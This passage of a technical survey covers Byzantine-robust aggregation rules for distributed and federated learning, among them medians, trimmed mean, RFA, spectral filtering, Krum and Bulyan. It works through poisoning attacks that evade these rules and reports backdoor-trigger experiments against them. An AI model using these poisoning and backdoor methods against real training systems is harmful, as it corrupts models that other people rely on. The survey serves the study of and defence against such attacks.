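For the first parameter, the sorted values are 1, 3, 3, 6, 7 and 28. The median is halfway between 3 and 6, and the trimmed mean averages 3, 3, 6 and 7. The geometric median is (4, 3) because the six vectors form three pairs on opposite sides of that point, and the pulls within each pair cancel. The pairs are (6, 5) with (3, 2), (7, 0) with (3, 4), and (1, 2) with the Byzantine vector. If the attacker moves ten times further out along the same line, to about (280, 95), the average becomes (50, 18) and no other output changes. The order of the rules in the table depends on these particular numbers.

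### Error rates

Let s = N/n be the number of samples per worker. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* proves that no algorithm can have an error of smaller order than

δ/√s + 1/√N

when d is held fixed. A single worker's gradient has an error of about 1/√s. Averaging reduces it to 1/√N, but attackers can always cause a bias of about δ/√s, because they can pass for honest workers with slightly unusual data.

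The trimmed mean matches this bound for strongly convex losses, up to logarithmic factors. The median's error bound has an additional 1/s term, because gradients often have a skewed distribution, whose median differs from its mean even without attackers. This gap shrinks as each worker averages over more samples, because averaging makes the distribution more symmetric. The extra term stops mattering once each worker has at least about as many samples as there are workers.

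The following values are for a hundred workers, ten of them Byzantine. They leave out constants, logarithms and d, so they show only how the errors scale.

| Samples per worker | Trimmed mean (and lower bound) | Coordinate-wise median | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.163 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0032 |

In return, the theorem for the trimmed mean needs a stronger assumption than the bounded variance and bounded skewness that suffice for the median. It requires each partial derivative to be sub-exponential, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially with their size.

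For neural networks, the small print matters more than the rates. The median's theorem requires

δ + √(d·log(…)/(n(1 − δ))) + 0.47·S/√s < 1/2

where S bounds the skewness. The middle term alone forces n to be more than 4d, so a model with a million parameters would need over four million workers. The paper bounds S by 480 for a simple linear regression, and with that value each worker would need over 200,000 samples, though the true skewness is probably much lower. The trimmed mean's theorem has no such condition, but its error bound is proportional to d. The paper acknowledges that its dependence on d may not be optimal.

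The rules still did well in a small experiment. Forty workers trained a logistic regression on MNIST, and two of them had wrong labels, with every digit y replaced by 9 − y. Averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without the bad workers. With them, averaging reached 76.8%, the median 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. Wrong labels are a more realistic fault than the enormous vectors in Krum's experiments, because the bad gradients have ordinary sizes. But the two workers were not designed to exploit the rule, and later attacks defeated medians with small, coordinated shifts.

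The paper also includes a version with one round of communication, in which each worker trains a model on its own data and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the trained models. For quadratic losses, this version has the same error rate as the multi-round median method.

Both rules are still in use. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies them to classification problems in which only a few parameters matter. The resulting error matches that of a centralised method when δ is about 1/√n, the point at which the two terms of the lower bound are equal. Because of the sparsity, the error rate depends on d only through log d. The experiments use synthetic data.

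### A geometric median that never sees the updates

Federated learning often uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum or average of the participants' updates. This protects users' privacy but is a problem for robust rules, because Krum needs the distances between individual updates and coordinate-wise medians need sorted individual values.

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, found that the geometric median can be computed from averages alone. Their method, RFA, uses a variant of Weiszfeld's algorithm, a classical procedure based on the fact that the geometric median is a weighted average in which distant vectors have small weights. Each device k holds an update wₖ, here the model parameters after some local training, and has a weight αₖ proportional to its amount of data. One iteration goes like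 this:

1. The server sends its current guess z to the devices.
2. Device k computes βₖ = αₖ / max(ν, ‖z − wₖ‖).
3. Secure aggregation returns Σβₖwₖ / Σβₖ, which becomes the next guess.

The small constant ν (10⁻⁶ in the experiments) prevents division by zero when z equals one of the updates. The server never sees an individual update or weight.

In the six-worker example, with equal αₖ, the first guess is the average, (8, 4). The Byzantine vector is 21.2 away from it and the nearest honest vector is 2.2 away, so the Byzantine vector gets about a tenth as much weight as that honest one. The next three guesses are (5.55, 3.33), (4.89, 3.27) and (4.54, 3.17), which reduce the distance to the true geometric median, (4, 3), from 4.1 to 0.57.

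Pillutla and colleagues prove that the excess in total distance falls at least as fast as 1/t after t iterations, up to an error of ν/2. In practice, they find that three to five iterations give a good solution. They use three, so each round requires three times as much communication as plain averaging. RFA does not require an estimate of f.

RFA tolerates only some Byzantine behaviour. A corrupted device may train on false data or submit arbitrary parameters wₖ, but it must then keep them fixed and compute βₖ correctly. A device that broke either rule could control the result, because each iteration is still an average and the server cannot inspect the individual inputs. Pillutla and colleagues state that no method built only from secure averages can be robust to such a device, and suggest that secure hardware on the devices could address this.

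Their convergence theorem covers least-squares regression when all devices draw data from the same distribution and fewer than half are corrupted. In one example with a quarter of the devices corrupted, the theorem requires about 700 participating devices per round.

The experiments were more realistic. In one task, 1,000 devices each held one person's handwritten characters. In the other, 628 devices each held the lines of one Shakespeare character, and the model had to predict the next letter. Corrupted devices had either bad data (photographic negatives or reversed text) or parameters chosen to reverse the sign of the overall average.

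With bad data, RFA was more accurate than averaging for a linear model, but about equally accurate for the two neural networks. Under the sign-reversing attack, RFA converged, while averaging diverged in every case except the Shakespeare network with 1% corruption, where an attacker took part in only about one round in twenty. This attack targets the average, so the results show little about how RFA would perform against an attack on the geometric median.

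### The cost of many dimensions

All three rules have a weakness that grows with the number of parameters, d. Suppose the honest gradients have independent noise with standard deviation 1 in every parameter. With a million parameters, each honest gradient is about √d = 1,000 away from the true gradient, and the honest gradients' deviations from it are almost perpendicular to one another.

Now let a fraction δ of the workers pull the geometric median in one direction. If it moves by t, each honest vector pulls back along that direction with a strength of only t/√(d + t²), because most of its pull goes sideways. The forces balance when

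(1 − δ) · t/√(d + t²) = δ, which gives t = δ√d/√(1 − 2δ)

For δ = 0.1 and a million parameters, t is about 112, although the honest noise along that direction is only 1. The coordinate-wise rules have a similar weakness, since attackers can shift every parameter slightly, and d equal shifts add up to a vector √d times as long as each one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) show more generally, in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, that the worst-case error of all three rules is at least of order √(δd) times the noise in the noisiest direction.

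An error of 112 is only slightly larger than that of the plain average of a hundred honest gradients, which is √(d/n) = 100. But when workers draw fresh batches, the average's error points in a new random direction each round and mostly cancels out, whereas attackers can push in the same direction every round.

### Spectral filtering

Theoretical computer scientists had found how to avoid the √d factor shortly before Krum. Diakonikolas and Kane's 2019 survey, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, reports that until then there was no known efficient algorithm for robustly estimating a mean in many dimensions, even under natural assumptions about the data. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced filtering, which uses the variance that attackers cause to find them.

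To move the average by t in some direction, a fraction δ of the vectors must lie about t/δ away in that direction, which adds about t²/δ to the variance there. The server therefore finds the direction in which the received vectors vary most, which is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix. It removes vectors that lie far out along that direction, then repeats, because attackers may have shifted the average in several directions. Once no direction has much more variance than the noise in the honest vectors would explain, the remaining bias is at most about √δ times that noise in its largest direction. In the example, that is about 0.3 instead of 112.

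That comparison assumes more workers than parameters. A hundred random vectors in a million dimensions have a sample variance of about d/n = 10,000 in some directions even without an attack, so the filter has to tolerate that much variance. The bias can then reach about √(0.1 · 10,000), or 32. Filtering still gives a smaller bias, but by a factor of three or four rather than several hundred.

Su and Xu (2018) followed up their work with Chen by bringing filtering to distributed training in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) compares the squared errors, which are of order d²/N for the coordinate-wise rules, fd/N for Chen and colleagues' method and, if δ is constant, d/N for Su and Xu's. Filtering thus removes the factor f, but Su and Xu's proof requires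 about d² samples, which is a trillion for a model with a million parameters.

Data and Diggavi extended filtering to stochastic gradients, non-convex losses and workers with different data. Their method tolerates Byzantine behavior in up to a quarter of the workers, and their proof requires about dn samples instead of d². Their error bound has a heterogeneity term that larger batches cannot reduce and an attack term that grows with d but shrinks with larger batches.

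The usual objection to filtering is that it takes too much memory and computation. For a million parameters, the covariance matrix has a trillion entries, which take up four terabytes at single precision. Zhu and colleagues give the server's running time as about δn²d³ for standard filtering, compared with nd for the median or trimmed mean. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) kept the median and trimmed mean as options, describing them as simple, fast and still good in low dimensions.

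### Cheaper filters

Three papers have claimed the first algorithm of this strength whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the input size, nd. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) uses a specialised kind of convex optimisation, and its running time increases as δ gets smaller. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) gave another algorithm and a related outlier detector, which ran on data with up to 8,192 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2022 that such methods could let robust training use as little computation as the median, up to logarithmic factors.

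Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) made the third claim in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*. Others had already reached that speed in theory, but they tested their rule, RandEigen, by training neural networks. RandEigen multiplies the gradients by a random matrix, which greatly reduces the number of entries in each one but nearly preserves the distances between them. With the paper's settings, a gradient with 262,144 entries shrinks to about 1,250. The server finds the direction of largest variance among the shortened vectors and uses it to choose which full-length gradients to remove. It stops when the largest variance stabilizes, so it needs no advance estimate of the noise in the honest gradients.

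Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per step and older filters about 37, while plain averaging took less than a hundredth of a second. To save memory, the older filters cut each gradient into pieces of 1,000 entries and filtered each piece separately, which loses the theoretical guarantee. The HiDRA attack exploits this splitting. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy to 9.8% with an older filter, but accuracy with RandEigen was 93.4%, close to the 94.5% without attackers. RandEigen also kept 92.7% accuracy when 20 workers fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters.

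The speed comparison somewhat overstates RandEigen's advantage, because a server with few workers never has to build the covariance matrix. It can find the top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a trial direction. Each multiplication uses only inner products with the n gradients and takes time proportional to nd. HiDRA is also a favourable test for RandEigen, because it was designed to target features that RandEigen lacks.

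The guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. It requires δ < 1/12 and allows a bias of √20·(2/δ + 2) times the honest gradients' standard deviation in their noisiest direction. This factor is about 116 at δ = 1/12 and 900 at δ = 0.01. The proof must be loose, because the bound rises as δ falls and fewer attackers cannot do more damage. The standard deviation is calculated from the gradients actually received, and it also grows with d when there are few workers.

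Other recent work reduces the computation that older rules need. *SpectralKrum* (2025) learns the main directions of honest updates from the results of past rounds, runs Krum within those directions, and discards updates that stray too far outside them. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses random projections to speed up any rule based on distances between whole vectors, including Krum and the geometric median. It says the computation time of such rules grows faster than linearly in the number of parameters, but for those two the growth is linear. Projection can still save time because the server compares shorter vectors. It does not remove the √d factor from the geometric median's error, which is present even when the median is computed exactly.

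## Bulyan: limiting what an attacker can do to each parameter

An error of order √d is most dangerous when attackers put all of it into one parameter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed that attackers can do this to Krum without contradicting its proof. Krum's theorem guarantees that the gradient shrinks to zero, but a neural network's loss has many points where the gradient is zero, and at some of them the model is useless. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had both worked on Krum themselves. The paper's remedy, Bulyan, runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly and then limits the error in each parameter. It tolerates attackers controlling up to about a quarter of the workers, whereas Krum tolerates almost half.

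### A thousand times the noise

In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters, suppose honest gradients have independent noise with standard deviation 1 in each parameter. Each honest gradient is then about 1,000 from the true gradient and about 1,414 from every other honest gradient. An attacker who sees the honest gradients can average them, which removes most of the noise, and then add 1,000 to the average in one parameter. The result is also about 1,414 from every honest gradient. Krum uses only distances, so it can't distinguish this vector from an honest one. Random noise would take about a million rounds to move a parameter as far as this vector moves it in one.

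Attackers who collude can introduce a larger error. Suppose nine of 39 workers send identical copies of the forged vector, with an error of a in the chosen parameter. Each Krum score is then the sum of squared distances to a vector's 28 nearest neighbours. Eight of a forged vector's neighbours are copies of itself at distance zero, so its score is about 20 · (10⁶ + a²). An honest vector's score is about 28 · 2 · 10⁶ once a exceeds 1,000. Krum therefore selects the forged vector for any a up to about 1,340.

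In general, the attackers' margin in a single parameter is of order σ, which is √d times an honest worker's noise in that parameter. For a rule that measures distance with a different p-norm (the pth root of the summed pth powers of the differences), the Bulyan paper puts the margin at the pth root of d or more.

All this is consistent with Krum's theorem. With 39 workers and nine attackers, the theorem requires σ to be below about 5.5% of the true gradient's length, so an error of 1.34σ is at most about 7% of that length, and the step still goes downhill. But a typical entry of a gradient with a million parameters is only a thousandth of the gradient's length, so the error in the chosen parameter can be about seventy times as large as a typical entry.

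In the lecture slides *Robust Distributed Learning*, El Mhamdi explains this geometrically. Krum keeps its expected output inside a cone around the true gradient, and in very high dimensions a cone is extremely wide. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this in three dimensions, with two honest gradients that lie in a plane and point towards a good minimum. The attacker's vector leaves the plane and points towards a poor minimum. It can deviate by about √3 times the disagreement between the honest workers, and Krum can still select it. In d dimensions, the factor grows to √d.

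If the loss were convex, the honest gradients would bring the parameter back once the attack stopped. With a non-convex loss, the attack may have moved the model near a different minimum, and the honest gradients then take it there. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that non-convexity can also help the defenders, because noise from a clumsy attacker may push the model out of a poor minimum.

### Fifty epochs of attack

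The Bulyan paper tested the attack on two image classifiers: a fully connected network with about 80,000 parameters for MNIST and a convolutional network with about a million for CIFAR-10. The server used Krum, GeoMed (a geometric-median-type rule) or Brute (the exhaustive search for the tightest group of n − f vectors).

In one test, the attackers stopped after 50 epochs. (An epoch in this paper appears to be a single round, not a pass through the data.) With Krum and GeoMed, the MNIST models were still useless 950 epochs later. The attack must have pushed them into a region that honest gradients could not move them out of, as the argument about non-convex losses predicts.

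Brute survived this test, but with 39 workers and nine attackers the server would have to examine about 212 million groups in every round.

### Selecting vectors, then averaging values

Bulyan needs a base rule, for which the experiments used Krum. One round goes like this:

1. The server applies the base rule to the n received vectors and moves the winner to a selection set. It repeats this with the remaining vectors until the set contains n − 2f of them.
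2. For each parameter, the server finds the median of the n − 2f selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

Some base rules compute a new vector instead of choosing a received one. With such a rule, the server selects the received vector closest to the rule's output, according to the description of Bulyan in *FedGraM* (2025).

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so seven workers can tolerate one attacker. Suppose the server has selected five of seven vectors, including the forged one, and their values for the attacked parameter are 0.8, 0.95, 1.1, 1.3 and 1,000. The median is 1.1. The server averages the three values closest to it, 0.95, 1.1 and 1.3, which leaves out the forged value of 1,000 and gives about 1.12.

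The paper's main configuration, 39 workers with f = 9, just meets the requirement. The server selects 21 vectors and averages only three values per parameter. A lower f lets it use far more of them:

| f, with n = 39 | Vectors selected | Values averaged per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 35 |
| 5 | 29 | 19 |
| 9 | 21 | 3 |

### Why the error in each parameter stays small

At most f of the selected vectors are Byzantine, and n ≥ 4f + 3 ensures that most are honest. The median for each parameter therefore lies between two honest values. The server then discards the 2f values farthest from the median. At least f of the discarded values are honest, and every value the server keeps is at least as close to the median as those are. The average of the kept values is therefore no farther from the median than some honest value, even if some of the kept values are Byzantine.

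The spread of the honest values thus limits the error in each parameter. If the noise is the same in all d parameters, its standard deviation in each is σ/√d, and the error is of that order. In the example with a million parameters, nine attackers could shift one parameter by about 1,340 units under Krum. Under Bulyan they can shift it by only a few units, because thirty honest values with standard deviation 1 typically span about four units.

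The proof in the Bulyan paper gets σ/√d by dividing a bound on the whole vector by √d. That is reasonable for a typical parameter, but noise in real networks isn't spread evenly across parameters, and an attacker can change a parameter more when its gradients are unusually noisy.

Bulyan also does little to limit the total error, since small shifts in every parameter add up just as they do under the coordinate-wise median. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, call a rule strong only if its total error does not grow with d. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use "strong Byzantine resilience" to mean convergence together with an expected error of order 1/√d in each parameter. Bulyan meets only the second definition. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) described an attack that gets past both of Bulyan's stages.

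Bulyan's convergence depends on its base rule. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives Bulyan with Krum the same noise condition as Krum alone, and researchers who checked this condition in real training runs found that it almost never held. The limit on each parameter does not depend on this condition, because it follows from counting honest values.

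The selection has a small flaw. When the server chooses the last of the n − 2f vectors, only 2f + 1 are left to choose from, two fewer than Krum's theorem requires. Both *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* and El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a version that stops at n − 2f − 2 vectors, which avoids the problem. With 39 workers and f = 9, this version selects 19 vectors and averages only one value per parameter, so its output is their coordinate-wise median.

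### The cost when nobody attacks

In the paper's experiments with 39 workers, nine of them attackers, Bulyan withstood the attack that had defeated the other rules. According to the abstract, it converged as if the server had used only the honest gradients. Bulyan was designed to stop this attack, so the result supports the theory but is little evidence of how Bulyan handles other attacks.

The paper also tests Bulyan with f = 9 and no attackers. Bulyan then needed larger batches than averaging to be equally accurate, which the abstract calls "a reasonable cost". For each parameter, Bulyan averages only three of the 39 values, but it chooses them from the middle of 21. If the noise is normally distributed, the result is about as accurate as the average of 14 gradients. Workers would then need batches nearly three times as large to match the average of all 39, compared with 39 times as large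 for Krum alone, which uses a single gradient.

The server's computation time grows as n²d, as it does for Krum. Bulyan runs Krum many times, but the server needs to compute the distances between vectors only once per round.

### Multi-Bulyan

In May 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Multi-Bulyan, which uses more of the gradients than Bulyan does. At each selection step, the server computes the Multi-Krum average of the best-scoring vectors still available and stores it separately. It then moves only the single best-scoring vector to the selection set. For each parameter, the server takes the median of the selected vectors' values and averages the values from the stored averages that are closest to that median.

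With 11 workers and f = 2, there are five selection steps, and the stored averages cover seven, six, five, four and three gradients. For each parameter, the final output takes its value from one of these averages, so every value is an average of at least three gradients.

The main speed claim for Multi-Bulyan is that, without attackers, it should progress (n − 2f − 2)/n times as fast as averaging, measured in rounds. For a hundred workers, that is 96% as fast with f = 1, 78% with f = 10 and 50% with f = 24, the largest number it allows. The proof treats the output as an average of n − 2f − 2 gradients, which is only roughly how the algorithm works.

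In experiments added to a revised version of the paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 431,080 parameters on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing, using 11 workers, f = 2 and no attack. They tried batches of 5 to 50 images and recorded the best accuracy in 3,000 steps. Multi-Krum and Multi-Bulyan came close to averaging, while the coordinate-wise median was noticeably worse. The researchers attribute this to the median keeping the equivalent of only one gradient. That can't be the full explanation, because with normally distributed noise the median of 11 values is about as accurate as the average of seven. The median's bias on skewed gradients probably contributed.

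The abstract also describes the server's computation as O(d), "like averaging". This is true only for a fixed number of workers, since the time grows with n² for Multi-Bulyan and with n for averaging. The paper compares Multi-Bulyan's speed on a graphics card with that of the median function in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Multi-Bulyan was faster with up to nine workers at 100,000 parameters, and with up to 15 workers at ten million. The paper argues that real deployments typically have fewer than 20 workers per server, because communication becomes a bottleneck. Memory on the card limited the Multi-Bulyan tests to fewer than 24 workers, so the timings don't cover large clusters.

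The claim that Multi-Bulyan is as robust as Bulyan is harder to accept, because its proof, a few lines that refer back to the Bulyan paper, seems to have a gap. Bulyan's limit on each parameter requires most of the values to come from honest workers, but Multi-Bulyan's values are averages, and each may include Byzantine gradients. The attackers' gradients would have to score well enough to enter every average, but never so well that the server selects them and removes them from the list. The attackers could then shift the same parameter in every average. With 39 workers, each average covers between 10 and 28 gradients, so nine forged ones would make up about a third of even the largest. None of the revised paper's experiments tests this, because none includes an attack.

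### A quarter instead of a half

With 39 workers, Krum can tolerate 18 attackers and Bulyan only nine. Whether Bulyan's extra protection justifies this lower tolerance depends on who might attack and what the alternatives are.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that a rule like Krum may be enough against attackers whose computing power is similar to the server's. They estimate that with 100 workers and a billion parameters, finding the most harmful vector that Krum would still accept takes about 10²⁰ operations per step. But this figure assumes a precision of one part in a billion, which an attacker hardly needs. An attacker can instead average the honest gradients and add a large number to one parameter. This takes about as many operations as the server's own averaging, plus some trial and error to find how large the number can be. Seeing every honest gradient in time is probably harder for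 the attacker than doing this computation.

The coordinate-wise median of all n values also protects against a large error in one parameter. It lies between two honest values whenever fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, so it limits the error in a similar way without requiring the Byzantine share to stay below a quarter. El Mhamdi writes in slides that the attack "breaks the median also", but this can only refer to the geometric median, which attackers can pull a long way in one direction. Bulyan's advantage over the coordinate-wise median is its selection stage, which excludes vectors that are far away overall and lets Krum's convergence theorem apply to Bulyan. That advantage is modest if the theorem's noise condition rarely holds.

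The lower tolerance hardly matters in a data centre where about 1% of machines fail. With a hundred workers and f = 1, Bulyan would still average 96 values for each parameter. It matters more in federated learning, where one person may be able to register many devices and the operator has no reliable upper limit for f.

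## Attacks that stay within the normal spread of gradients

Bulyan stops an attacker who hides one enormous error among a million ordinary values. Like Krum and the medians, it protects the model by limiting the influence of outliers, but two papers from 2019 showed that vectors can do harm without being outliers. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* adds a small error to every parameter. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) reversed the gradient and found that Krum accepts the reversed vector if it is short.

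A construction from a proof by Bareilles and colleagues shows how a rule can keep false values and discard honest ones. Suppose two honest workers send −1 and six send 0, so the honest average is −0.25, while two attackers send 0.99. The attackers' values are slightly closer to the majority at 0 than the honest −1s are, so Multi-Krum with m = 8 keeps the attackers' values and discards the two −1s. It returns about +0.25, which has the wrong sign.

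### One standard deviation, every round

In *A Little Is Enough*, the attackers estimate the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of the honest values for each parameter j. They all send μⱼ + z·σⱼ, with the same z for every parameter. When all workers draw from the same data, the attackers can make these estimates without seeing the honest gradients, by computing correct gradients on their own machines.

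The attackers want to move their values as many standard deviations, z, from the mean as they can without standing out. Suppose they control 24 of 50 workers. A majority is 26, so they need two honest workers with values further out than theirs, which makes the attackers' value the median. Two out of 50 is 4%, and 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the paper sets z = 1.75.

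This calculation is a little too optimistic because only 26 of the 50 workers are honest, and on average only one of them has a value beyond 1.75. The chance that at least two do is about 28% for each parameter. But the attackers lose little when fewer than two do, because the median still falls among the largest honest values.

A single shift of this size would hardly matter. But a standard deviation is never negative, so these attackers push every parameter in the same direction in every round, and the errors add up.

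Krum's distances do not expose the attack. The squared distance between two independent honest gradients is 2σ² on average, where σ is an honest worker's total noise. The forged vector's squared distance from an honest gradient is (1 + z²)σ², so when z is below 1, the forged vector is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another. When z = 1, these distances are equal, but Krum still selects the forged vector because the attackers all submit identical copies of it, which are at distance zero from one another. On CIFAR-10, attackers controlling only 5% of the workers reduced accuracy under Krum by a third.

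Bulyan has the same weakness because it uses Krum to select vectors. With 51 workers, 12 of them attackers, it selects 27 vectors, which may include all 12 forged ones. Selection can raise the attackers' share from 24% to 44% before the server starts trimming.

*A Little Is Enough* tested the rules on CIFAR-10 with 20% of workers as attackers and a shift of one standard deviation. Without an attack, the network reached 59.6% accuracy. The reported drops must be percentages of that figure, since accuracy cannot fall by 66 points from 59.6%.

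| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

MNIST was harder to attack than CIFAR-10. When every worker shifted its values by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes this to honest workers agreeing more closely on an easy task, which makes a standard deviation a smaller distance.

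### Why averaging did best

If a fifth of the workers add one standard deviation, the average moves by a fifth of a standard deviation. The trimmed mean in these tests, which averages the n − 2f values closest to the median, moves much further. Suppose ten of 51 workers are attackers and the honest values are normally distributed. The server keeps all ten false values because they are close enough to the median. It discards 20 honest values, and about 14 of those lie on the opposite side, where they would have balanced the attack. The result is about half a standard deviation from the honest average. Krum returns the forged vector, which is one standard deviation away.

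These estimates agree well with the measured accuracies. Accuracy was 28% when every worker shifted by half a standard deviation, not far below the trimmed mean's 33%, and 21% when every worker shifted by a full one, close to Krum's 20%.

But averaging did well only because the attackers kept their changes small. The average shifts by a fifth of whatever they add, and a single worker can dictate the output by sending a large enough vector. *A Little Is Enough* suggests a hybrid attack for when the attackers don't know the server's aggregation rule. One attacker sends an enormous vector in case the server averages, and the others send the small shift in case it uses a robust rule.

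In the paper's backdoor experiments, the attack's success depended on the size of the shift, z. A backdoor makes a model misclassify any input that contains a trigger, here a bright square in the corner of an image, but leaves the model working normally on other inputs. With z = 0.2 on MNIST, the trigger worked on at least 99.9% of images under the three robust rules, but on only 36.9% under averaging. When the attackers raised z to 1 and gave the backdoor more weight in their training, the trigger worked on every image under averaging.

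Averaging can be the right choice if something other than the aggregation rule limits what a bad worker can send. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) studies attackers who can only mislabel their training data. It proves that when the workers' data differ enough, no rule can achieve an error of lower order than averaging does. That result does not cover Byzantine workers, who can send any vector.

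### Making the step point uphill

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta start from the fact that gradient descent depends on direction. If g is the true gradient and F the server's output, they require

⟨g, E F⟩ ≥ 0

so that the loss at least does not rise on average. A limit on the distance between F and g does not guarantee this. Once g is shorter than the limit, as tends to happen late in training, F can point the opposite way.

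The criterion largely dates from the Krum paper, whose definition of Byzantine resilience already required a positive inner product. But Krum's theorem assumes the noise is small compared with the gradient, and Xie and colleagues showed what attackers can do when it is not.

Their example for the median has five numbers. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, which are obvious outliers. The median of all five is −0.1, a value sent by an honest worker, but its sign is opposite to that of the honest average, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

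When the attackers are one short of a majority, they can always force the median to the smallest honest value, or to the largest. Xie and colleagues prove that this reverses the average step if every entry gⱼ of the true gradient satisfies

|gⱼ| < s/√(n − f − 1)

where s is the smallest standard deviation of the honest values for any parameter. With 25 workers and 12 attackers, the gradient entries must be smaller than 0.29 s. This bound holds for any distribution, and the attack usually works against larger gradients too. The smallest of 13 normally distributed values is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean.

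Against Krum, all attackers send −ε·v̄, where v̄ is the average of the honest vectors and ε is a small positive number. The theorem covers the largest number of attackers that Krum allows, f = (n − 3)/2. Krum selects the attackers' vector if

1. every honest vector lies within ‖v̄‖ of v̄,
2. any two honest vectors are at least ε‖v̄‖ apart, and
3. n − f > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

An attacker's score is the sum of n − f − 2 squared distances, all but two of which are zero because they are distances to identical copies. The other two distances are each at most (2 + ε)‖v̄‖. In an honest worker's score, each of the n − f − 2 distances is at least ε‖v̄‖. Adding workers therefore raises the honest scores but not the upper bound on the attackers' score. The theorem requires at least 21 honest workers for ε = 1 and 885 for ε = 0.1.

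In practice, far fewer are enough. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers send −0.1. The attackers' Krum score is 0.0244 and the best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1. Xie and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 11 of them attackers. Krum failed with ε = 0.1 and ε = 1 but withstood ε = 10. Krum looked safe in its original experiments because the reversed gradients there were all very long.

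With 12 attackers out of 25, the median failed against reversed gradients, and training stalled even when the attackers sent only zeros. In an earlier test, mislabelled digits had done little harm to the median. Xie and colleagues think it very likely that mislabelling puts false values on both sides of the honest ones, so they partly cancel. Their own attacks are much more harmful, but their experiments use nearly as many attackers as the rules can tolerate. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* needed only a fifth of the workers.

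### Attacks designed for a particular rule

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice of false vectors as an optimisation problem, whereas the other two attacks of 2019 use simple formulas. In each round, the attackers work out whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, then look for the vectors that push the server's output furthest in the opposite direction.

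To attack Krum, the attackers take the current model and move every parameter by the same amount λ in the harmful direction. They start with a large λ and halve it until Krum selects the resulting model. One attacker sends this model, and the others send near-copies to improve its score.

The best attack against the trimmed mean is to send values just outside the range of the honest values. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are attackers and send values below the smallest honest one. The server discards the 20 lowest values, which are all the false ones, but also the 20 highest, which are all honest. It then averages the lower three-quarters of the honest values. If the honest values are normally distributed, the result is about 0.42 standard deviations below their average.

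Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 100 workers, 20 of them attackers. The workers held somewhat different data, which makes attacks easier. In the "partial knowledge" version, the attackers see only the models on the machines they control. The figures are error rates for a neural network on MNIST:

| Rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
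| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Krum does worst because its whole update comes from one attacker. Random noise of ordinary size had almost no effect on any of the three rules. The attacks transfer only partly to rules they were not designed for. In a test with a simpler model, for example, the attack on the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum.

This kind of attack does much more harm to averaging than to the medians. Fang and colleagues ran their trimmed-mean attack against averaging on a subset of MNIST, and the error rose from 10% to 54% with partial knowledge and to 69% with full knowledge. The median's error rose from 13% to 19% and 21%, respectively. With partial knowledge, the attackers send values three to four standard deviations from the mean, so 20 attackers among 100 workers move the average by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. Larger values would move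 the average further, but the trimmed mean never moves by more than about 0.42 standard deviations.

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reports the same reversal in tests of both kinds of attack on MNIST with 20% attackers. The small shift from *A Little Is Enough* lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points under averaging and by 7 to 8 under the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. The attack by Fang and colleagues lowered it by 85 points under averaging and by 12 to 21 under the other three rules.

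### Min-Max and Min-Sum

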